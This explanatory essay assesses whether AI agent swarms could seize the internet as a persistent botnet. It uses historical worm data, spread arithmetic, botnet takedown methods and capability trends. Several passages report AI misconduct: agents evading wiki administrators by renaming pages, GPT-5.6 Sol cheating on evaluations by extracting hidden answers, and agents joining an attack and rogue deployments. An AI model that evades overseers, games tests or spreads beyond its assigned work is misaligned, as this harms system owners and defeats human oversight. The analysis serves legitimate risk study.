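The first worm to spread across the internet by itself probably infected a larger share of it than any worm since. In November 1988 a student released the program, now called the Morris worm, on a network of about 60,000 computers. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, press accounts put the number of infected machines at about 6,000, or a tenth of the internet. That number is uncertain because somebody reportedly took an estimate that 10% of the computers at one university, MIT, were infected and applied it to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users elsewhere estimated that the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines.

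Later worms infected many more machines but a much smaller part of the internet. Slammer attacked a single Microsoft database product in January 2003. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. The internet then had roughly 170 million computers. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows, appeared in 2008. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, nearly everyone put its size above 5 million machines, and one estimate reached 15 million. The world had about a billion personal computers at the time, so Conficker infected perhaps 0.5% to 1.5% of them.

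Some botnets have higher official totals, but these often count internet addresses, and one machine can use many addresses over time. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that Conficker's infected machines appeared under 223 million addresses in 2009 alone. US officials linked 19 million addresses to 911 S5, which they shut down in 2024 and called probably the largest botnet ever, but it may well have had fewer machines at any one time than Conficker.

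In the most recent large case, on 19 March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and home routers. Industry analysts estimate that there are around 20 billion connected devices, not counting phones and computers. By that estimate, the four botnets together held about one device in 7,000.

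| Outbreak | Machines infected | Speed | Damage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 | Thousands overnight | $100,000 to $10 million | University experts wrote fixes, and most sites were clean in two days |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Cancelled flights and failed cash machines; no reliable total | It ran out of targets; filters then blocked its traffic |
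| Conficker, 2008 | 5 to 15 million at its peak | Millions within about two months | A $72 million fake-antivirus fraud, plus clean-up costs | Defenders blocked its control addresses, and its makers gave up |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | Nearly 65,000 in 20 hours | Major websites out of reach for hours | Gradual decline; the makers pleaded guilty in 2017 |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Hundreds of thousands | About 150 countries within days | Billions of dollars, according to the White House | A researcher set off its built-in off switch |
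| NotPetya, June 2017 | No reliable total | Whole company networks within hours | Over $10 billion, according to the White House | Victims disconnected and rebuilt their networks |
| Four botnets, March 2026 | Over 3 million together | Built up from late 2024 | Tens of thousands of dollars for some victims | Police seized servers and web addresses and pursued the operators |

On these figures, no program has held even 2% of the world's computers since the internet became large, far short of Amodei's "entire internet". Device counts understate the value of some captures, because one cloud company's control systems are worth more to an intruder than a million webcams, but none of these programs captured anything comparable.

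### Infecting a machine and keeping control of it

Several of the worst outbreaks gave nobody lasting control of the infected machines. Slammer had no way to receive commands. NotPetya wrecked the machines it reached, so its makers could not have used them afterwards. WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom, but it stopped spreading within a day, when the researcher known as MalwareTech registered a web address that the worm checked.

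Mirai's operators controlled the infected devices remotely and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the botnet for seven months. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, the study found 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices at the end of September 2016, 600,000 at the end of November, and about 100,000 three months later. Mirai's makers had published its code, so rival gangs competed for the same cameras and routers for much of that time.

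Conficker comes closest to fitting Amodei's word "persistent". Its makers lost control of most of the infected machines within months, and Asghari and colleagues describe the botnet as abandoned. Yet nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years later. The national centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. Owners seem to have removed it even more slowly than they replaced old Windows XP computers. Some internet providers may have decided that cleaning up a botnet nobody controlled was not worth the effort. But other criminals could still use the infected machines, and the researchers found that some also carried software from a second, active botnet.

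The best precedent for lasting control is the botnet 911 S5. US prosecutors say its operator built it from 2014 to 2022, mainly by hiding malicious code in free programs that people chose to install, and rented out the victims' internet connections. It lasted for years because the owners of the infected computers had little reason to notice it. The criminals who rented it stole billions of dollars from banks and government relief programmes rather than from those owners.

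A takeover that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage could not go unnoticed. The most conspicuous attacks in the table brought a response within days, while the networks that lasted for years gave most people no reason to act. A swarm could try to spread quietly and then attack, but to count as persistent it would have to survive the response to its attack.

### Why the spread slows down

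A worm spreads at first by doubling, so one infected machine becomes 1,048,576 after twenty doublings. If each doubling takes two days, in line with Anthropic's guess of "days" for a small AI model, that takes 40 days. It also requires that nobody removes any copies and that every copy keeps finding new machines to infect. The numbers below are illustrations, not a forecast, of what happens when those conditions fail.

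Doubling every two days means growing by about 41% a day. Suppose that owners clean a fixed share of the infected machines each day:

| Share cleaned each day | Doubling time | Time from one machine to a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 days | 40 days |
| 10% | 2.9 days | 57 days |
| 20% | 5.6 days | 112 days |
| 30% | None; the worm shrinks | Never |

If a worm doubles every two days, defenders must clean about 29% of infected machines a day to stop it from growing. Cleaning more than that makes the worm die out, while cleaning less only slows it. Few outbreaks have met such a high rate of removal across the whole internet, and Conficker's was a tiny fraction of it. But a worm that doubles every two days is also much slower than most well-known worms of the past.

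The other limit is the number of vulnerable machines. Suppose there are only a million. Once the worm has infected half of them, about half of its attacks on vulnerable machines hit one that is already infected, so each copy spreads half as fast. If *I* is the number of infected machines, *K* the number of vulnerable ones, *r* the early growth rate and *c* the cleaning rate, then *I* changes each day by *rI*(1 − *I*/*K*) − *cI*. Without cleaning, the worm would have infected half of the million machines after about 40 days and 90% after about 46.

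If people clean 10% of infected machines a day but leave the flaw open, the worm reinfects cleaned machines, and the infection settles at about 70% of the pool. If they also fix the flaw, the worm never infects more than about a third of the pool at once, and then it dies out.

The Slammer worm infected 90% of vulnerable machines in about ten minutes, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and at that rate it would have reached 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes. It slowed because its copies clogged the networks they were using and kept trying addresses where there was nothing new to infect. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took 37 minutes to double but infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many as Slammer, because far more machines were vulnerable to it.

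In 2002, before Slammer, three of the researchers who later studied the worm published a paper on how quickly an attacker could take over the internet. Bradner (2003), a columnist, summarised their answer as perhaps as little as 15 minutes and thought that Slammer had "more than vindicated" them. It did vindicate them about speed. They had also shown that people could not react fast enough to such a worm, and the first filters against Slammer went up long after it had infected almost every machine it could. But the machines it could infect were nowhere near most of the internet.

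OpenAI's agents have already outpaced people trying to remove their work, on the German programmers' wiki that they used as a message board. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese explainer, reports that the site's administrators deleted about 100 pages a day for several days while the agents created about 400. One agent noticed that pages seemed to be disappearing in alphabetical order and gave its backup pages names that began with "ZZZ". Writing a wiki page is far easier than capturing a computer, but the agents adjusted to how their pages were being deleted, which no worm in the table could do without its makers' help.

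### How defenders take botnets down

The usual way to stop a botnet is to cut it off from the people who run it. Infected machines regularly contact a server or web address for instructions. If the police seize the server, or defenders take over the address, the machines stay infected but get no new instructions. In March 2026 investigators seized web addresses and virtual servers, with help from about two dozen technology companies.

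Blocking a botnet's control addresses works only for as long as someone keeps it up. In late 2008 defenders cut off Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets, and the security company FireEye then registered the addresses that the infected machines would try next. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to, and the operators got their botnet back. The Conficker worm faced a better-organised group of companies and researchers. Its early versions generated 250 possible control addresses a day, and the group blocked them all. The makers raised the number to 50,000 a day, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries and organisations, and the group largely kept up. But in March 2009 a few mistakes in the blocking let the makers update about a million machines. The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, which required no control address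 that defenders could block.

This method works least well against a network without a centre, but a takedown is still possible. GameOver Zeus, a botnet for stealing from bank accounts, passed orders between infected machines, yet police and security companies in several countries disrupted it in 2014. Asghari and colleagues called that operation "more a tug of war" than a final victory. A swarm of agents would be even harder to disrupt, because its members could invent a new way of communicating when defenders closed the old one, as OpenAI's agents did when a rebuild erased their first message board.

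Internet providers can also filter a botnet's traffic, whether or not the network has a centre. Slammer was easy to filter because its traffic looked like almost nothing else on the internet, and many sites had blocked it within an hour. Moore and colleagues warned that if a worm used a common kind of traffic, filtering could do more harm than the worm, because it would also cut off ordinary users. Agents' messages might look much like ordinary web use, though the transfer of a model's weights would not.

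Patching is the only one of these methods that permanently reduces the number of vulnerable machines, and it works no matter who controls the botnet, but people do it slowly. Slammer appeared about six months after a fix for its flaw became available, and Conficker about four weeks after. The security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker fix in January 2009. Publicity can also help. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf's growth slowed somewhat after the security company Synthient revealed on 2 January how it was spreading. Several other botnets then copied the technique and began competing for the same devices.

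Arresting the people behind botnets has had mixed results. Mirai's three creators were in their early twenties or younger, and the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* records their guilty pleas. Nearly ten years later, Krebs on Security identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of Kimwolf, and its sources named a 15-year-old in Germany as the other prime suspect. If these identifications are right, it doesn't take much to build one of the world's largest botnets. A month after the March operation, the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* noted that services renting out DDoS attacks had "continued to proliferate" in recent years. A misaligned swarm would have no operators to arrest, and none who might get scared and stop, as Conficker's makers possibly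 did.

Filtering, patching and unplugging would therefore still work against a swarm without a centre, but seizures and arrests would be much less effective. According to GAO, though, some sites that unplugged during the Morris worm also cut themselves off from the messages explaining how to fix it.

### Damage without a takeover

Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024, which involved no attacker, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. That is nearly three times the number of devices in the four botnets of March 2026. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

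NotPetya also started from a trusted supplier. Hackers whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military sent it out through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread to multinational companies that did business in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, the highest official figure for any cyberattack. Some consultants published higher but less reliable totals for email worms of the early 2000s.

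The number of machines captured is a poor guide to the financial damage. Conficker captured millions, and the best-documented loss from it is the $72 million fraud. The March 2026 botnets could launch attacks of about 30 terabits per second, some 30 times the size of the attacks that Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes as the largest on public record in 2016. Yet victims reported losses in the tens of thousands of dollars. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure cost far more because they disabled computers that large organisations could not work without.

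Amodei wrote of potential damage in the "hundreds of billions of dollars", which is at least ten to twenty times the damage NotPetya did. No attack on record comes close, but the figure isn't absurd. The world economy produces a little over $300 billion worth of goods and services a day, so an outage that cut output by 5% for two weeks would cost more than $200 billion. Attackers could cause that without controlling the internet, but they would have to disable many more important systems than NotPetya did, or keep them down for longer. So far, victims have recovered from even the worst attacks within weeks.

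### What an AI model adds, and what it costs

An AI model would add little to a botnet that only floods websites with traffic. The Kimwolf botnet captured more than two million devices with ordinary software, and AI would not speed up a captured device's internet connection.

An AI agent that can work out new attacks could add a great deal once an ordinary botnet had run out of victims. It could move on to kinds of machine that the first attack did not fit, which would raise *K*, the size of the pool in the arithmetic above. A better worm of the old kind has a higher *r*, so it fills the same pool sooner. Copycats now compete with Kimwolf's successors for the same devices because none of them has an easy way to reach others. An agent might also lower *c* by changing its behavior when defenders learn to recognise it. This ability to adapt is the strongest reason to think that the history in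 the table might not repeat itself.

But a model is large, slow and conspicuous. Slammer was 376 bytes long, and a model with 9 billion parameters is around 24 million times that size. In the fastest case that 字母榜 describes from the experiments by Air and colleagues, an agent took 2 hours and 41 minutes to break into three machines in a row and copy itself to each. If every copy kept up that pace and never failed, the number of copies would double about once an hour, compared with every few seconds for Slammer. Defenders would have time to respond while the swarm was still small, if they noticed it.

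Owners would be more likely to notice a swarm that ran AI models on their devices than an ordinary botnet. Conficker's makers limited its use of each computer's processing power and bandwidth, which is one reason so many owners never found it. An AI model keeps the processor busy whenever it runs, though the owner of a TV box might notice only that films had started to stutter.

A mixed swarm would run the model on only a few powerful machines, so its hijacked cameras and routers would be no easier to detect than Kimwolf's devices were. But if defenders found the machines running the model, only an ordinary botnet would remain, which could keep following its last instructions but could not work out new ones.

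## How much could change in 6 to 12 months

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, so his window of 6 to 12 months runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. In the 12 weeks to early December, models made large gains on tests. OpenAI's Astra models captured a simulated network that was meant to stay difficult, and Zhou and Freeman showed small models doing many of the steps of self-replication. Changes outside the laboratory were smaller. Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and attackers tried to exploit two severe flaws in PHP, though no mass exploitation came to light. Nobody has publicly reported a swarm that ran its own model on captured machines, held a large botnet or caused wide disruption.

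The case for a short timeline therefore depends on trends continuing, mainly in how long agents can work, how well they hack, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known of these trends is in METR's "time horizon", a measure of task length. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that time. The curve is roughly 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the agent's horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would finish 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the agent itself may run for much less time.

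METR first found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. The newer figure is about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the maximum METR's tasks could then measure. The table extends that result arithmetically from April 2026, when the AI Security Institute was also testing the model, and is not a forecast.

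| If horizons double every | Horizon in mid-March 2027 | Horizon in mid-September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 48 hours | About 86 hours |
| 4 months | About 108 hours | About 304 hours |

If the faster trend continues, agents at the end of Amodei's window would finish about half of the tasks that take an expert seven or eight working weeks. An expert could carry out a serious break-in from start to finish in that time.

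The measurements are much less exact than the doubling times suggest. In its January revision, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31. Even after the revision, the upper end of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was 2.3 times the central estimate.

Cheating makes the measurements less reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made the tests a poor estimate of what the model could do, but it was a fairly good warning of how the model would behave. About two weeks later, agents running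 on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Hacking ability and AI's share of AI research

The AI Security Institute's results are more directly relevant to the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available in July, never captured the Zero Energy network, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra had captured it in every attempt. That is a very large gain in less than half a year. But the results come from only a few networks, so they are better evidence that models are improving than of how fast. The institute will also need a harder network to track further progress into 2027, because Astra already captures this one every time.

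Amodei expects faster progress mainly because AI now helps build AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure how fast the work goes. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%.

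AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the real speed-up could be larger. A heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be making progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, Newsroom America reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on one task whose result a computer can check, which is the kind of work where AI helps most.

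If research does go twice as fast, a year will bring as much progress as two years used to. Recent measurements already include part of that speed-up, so halving the four-month doubling time would count that part twice.

AI is also still some way from replacing human researchers. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based this on what it knew on 23 September, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even if he is right, that could happen more than a year after Amodei's window closes.

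### Why progress on tests may not carry over to defended networks

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse when a task called for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also fell short in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI ability.

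The likely explanation is how developers train the models. They reward successful attempts, which is easy when a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Breaking into a machine is also easy to check, because an agent either gains control or does not. Staying hidden in a company for three months is much harder to check, because the consequences of a careless step may take weeks to appear and a training run cannot easily include a real security team. Agents should therefore improve faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. METR's finding in May that agents were weaker at stealth than at engineering fits this explanation. The gap might not last, because developers could make evasion checkable too by training agents against simulated defenders.

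Staying in a network also differs from doing a long task in how the risk adds up. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each day of finding and removing an intruder from a network. The intruder would last 30 days about 21% of the time, and 180 days about 0.01% of the time. To have an even chance of lasting 180 days, it would have to cut the daily risk to about 0.4%. An agent that can do two months' worth of expert work therefore may not be able to keep a network for two months, although a swarm can improve its odds by returning after each removal or by holding many networks at once.

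Defenders will also be using better models. None of the three trends reflects this, because the tests keep the defences fixed while the attackers improve.

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman's projection has the earliest date. They expect models small enough for cheap devices to match GLM-5.2 on their replication test by the end of 2026 if small models "improve at their historical rate". According to Nolan, they tracked how quickly small, freely available models had improved and extended the trend. Zhou and Freeman add that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards, which would be just before the start of Amodei's window.

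GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest models that Zhou and Freeman class as small. When it came out in June, it led all open-weight models with a score of 51 on a general index of AI ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The projection therefore implies that a model one twenty-fifth of the size can match it, at least on this test, about six and a half months later.

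Models can improve a great deal without growing. GLM-5.2 is the same size as its predecessor, yet it scored 11 points higher on the index and 16 points higher, at 78%, on a test of command-line work. Setting up a model on an unfamiliar device is also a narrow job, so a small model might learn to do it well while remaining poor at most other things.

The newest small models do not yet support the projection. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, released in early December, scores 11 on the index, a rival more than twice its size, with 36 billion parameters, scores 14, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion, scores 6. These scores are far below GLM-5.2's 51, but the comparison may be unfair because Artificial Analysis occasionally changes what its index includes. The two higher-scoring models also use only a small part of their parameters for each word. A small model that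 used more of them might do better, although Muse Glimmer uses nearly all of its parameters and scores lower. The only direct check would be to run Anthropic's replication test on the newest models, and nobody seems to have published such a result.

Speed may be a bigger obstacle than the score. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B writes about 84,000 tokens for each task in the index, which would take two and a half days at 0.39 tokens a second, the speed of Anthropic's 15 linked TV boxes. A model that activates fewer parameters should run somewhat faster, but each mistake on such hardware would still waste hours.

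If no small model completes the test by the deadline, the trend will have been slower than Anthropic thought, though perhaps by only a few months. If one does, that will confirm the projection but not the warning, because the worm could enter the devices in that test without a login.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Once open-weight models are good enough, hackers can use them without fear that a provider will cut off their access. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each major open-weight model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

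| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December, no open-weight model had surpassed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, since its release. Its score matches what Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved by about 1 September, so it was 93 days behind. Mozilla reported a similar lag of about four months for Chinese models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

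On these figures, anyone with enough hardware can already run a model about as capable as the best one publicly available when Amodei wrote his essay. GPT-6.2 Astra was public by the start of December, so if the usual lag of two to six months holds, an open-weight model should match it by about June 2027 at the latest, which is inside the window.

Two things could make the real gap longer. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. METR, for instance, had assessed Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published its summary. Models with equal scores are also not always equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. They write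 that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement about it, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

Hacking ability may also improve at a different rate from other abilities, since a developer can try to leave it out. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain from one model to the next. Hacking probably depends largely on general skill with software, which no developer would want to remove. Someone who has the weights can also try to restore the lost ability with further training.

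These are all large models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so one copy stored at one byte per parameter needs at least 14 data-centre processors. Renting them would cost roughly $35 to $56 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues gave. A criminal group could easily afford that, but a misaligned swarm would have to find the money or capture the processors. The shrinking gap therefore helps human attackers sooner than it helps the kind of swarm Amodei described.

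### Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Most public predictions relevant to the next year don't address an internet takeover. The table lists the main predictions, with the forecaster's or reporter's own words in quotation marks.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, May 2026 | More robust rogue deployments inside AI companies become substantially more plausible | "Within months" | Partly borne out at OpenAI in July |
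| Clark, May 2026 | "60%+ chance" that an AI fully trains its successor | End of 2028 | Open |
| Cotra, after the August investigation | The best agents can probably set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment | End of February 2027 | Open |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Small models will "match this capability level", meaning GLM-5.2's, at their historical rate of progress | End of 2026 | No public result yet |
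| Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC, November 2026 | An "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks | "Coming months" | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | November 2027 | Open |

None of these comes from a prediction market, where people bet on a question with fixed rules for deciding the answer. A market on Amodei's sentence would be hard to run because he wrote about what a swarm could do, so if no attack happened, someone would have to decide whether one would have worked. People could more easily bet on whether a botnet run by AI agents will infect a million devices by a certain date.

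Recent forecasts about AI and hacking have tended to underestimate what models would soon do on tests and overestimate how quickly new abilities would lead to large attacks. The AI Security Institute, for example, did not expect any model to solve Zero Energy so soon. But the flood of attacks that many expected from better models had not arrived by September, and the PHP flaws in October did far less damage than people feared. Horne's prediction looks better, although the rise his agency described had begun in September, two months before he spoke.

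Attackers have to learn new tools, most already have methods that work, and defenders react to the same news. These are reasons to expect less real damage by September 2027 than the tests suggest. They are a weaker objection to Amodei, because he did not say how quickly anyone would use the capability. A misaligned swarm also would not need months to adopt new tools.

### What to watch before September 2027

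An event should change someone's mind only if one side expected it more than the other did. Suppose a reader thinks the warning has a 5% chance of being right. A result four times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong should raise that estimate to about 17%. Another large cyberattack by criminals who used AI should hardly change the estimate, since both sides expect more of those.

| What to watch | Would favour the warning | Would favour the doubters |
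|---|---|---|
| Replication by small models | A model of 30 billion parameters or fewer breaks into ordinary devices, copies itself and keeps going | Small models still fail to complete Anthropic's easier test by mid-2027 |
| Holding a network | Agents keep access for weeks against a security team that is looking for them | Defenders remove them within days, repeatedly and at a reasonable cost |
| Strong hardware | Agents hold hundreds of captured data-centre processors for weeks | Owners and cloud companies notice and recover them within hours |
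| Behavior of agents | Agents with normal safeguards seize machines nobody assigned them and keep them after the task | Outside evaluators with full access to several companies find no such cases |
| Open-weight hacking | A downloadable model solves Zero Energy or something harder | The gap in hacking ability widens well beyond six months |

Trials of agents against active defenders would be the most informative, because the two sides clearly predict opposite results and researchers could run one on a closed network within weeks. If agents failed in the spring of 2027, that would be strong evidence against a persistent botnet by September, though weaker if the newest private models had not taken part. Success would remove the strongest remaining reason to think agents could not hold a large part of the internet, though it would not show that they could hold all of it.

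A real worm that carried its own AI model would attract more attention than any trial, and we would learn more from its second month than from how fast it first spread. It might fade as its targets ran out, like past worms, or it might keep finding new kinds of machine to infect after people had fixed the flaws it started with, which no earlier worm has done without its makers' help.
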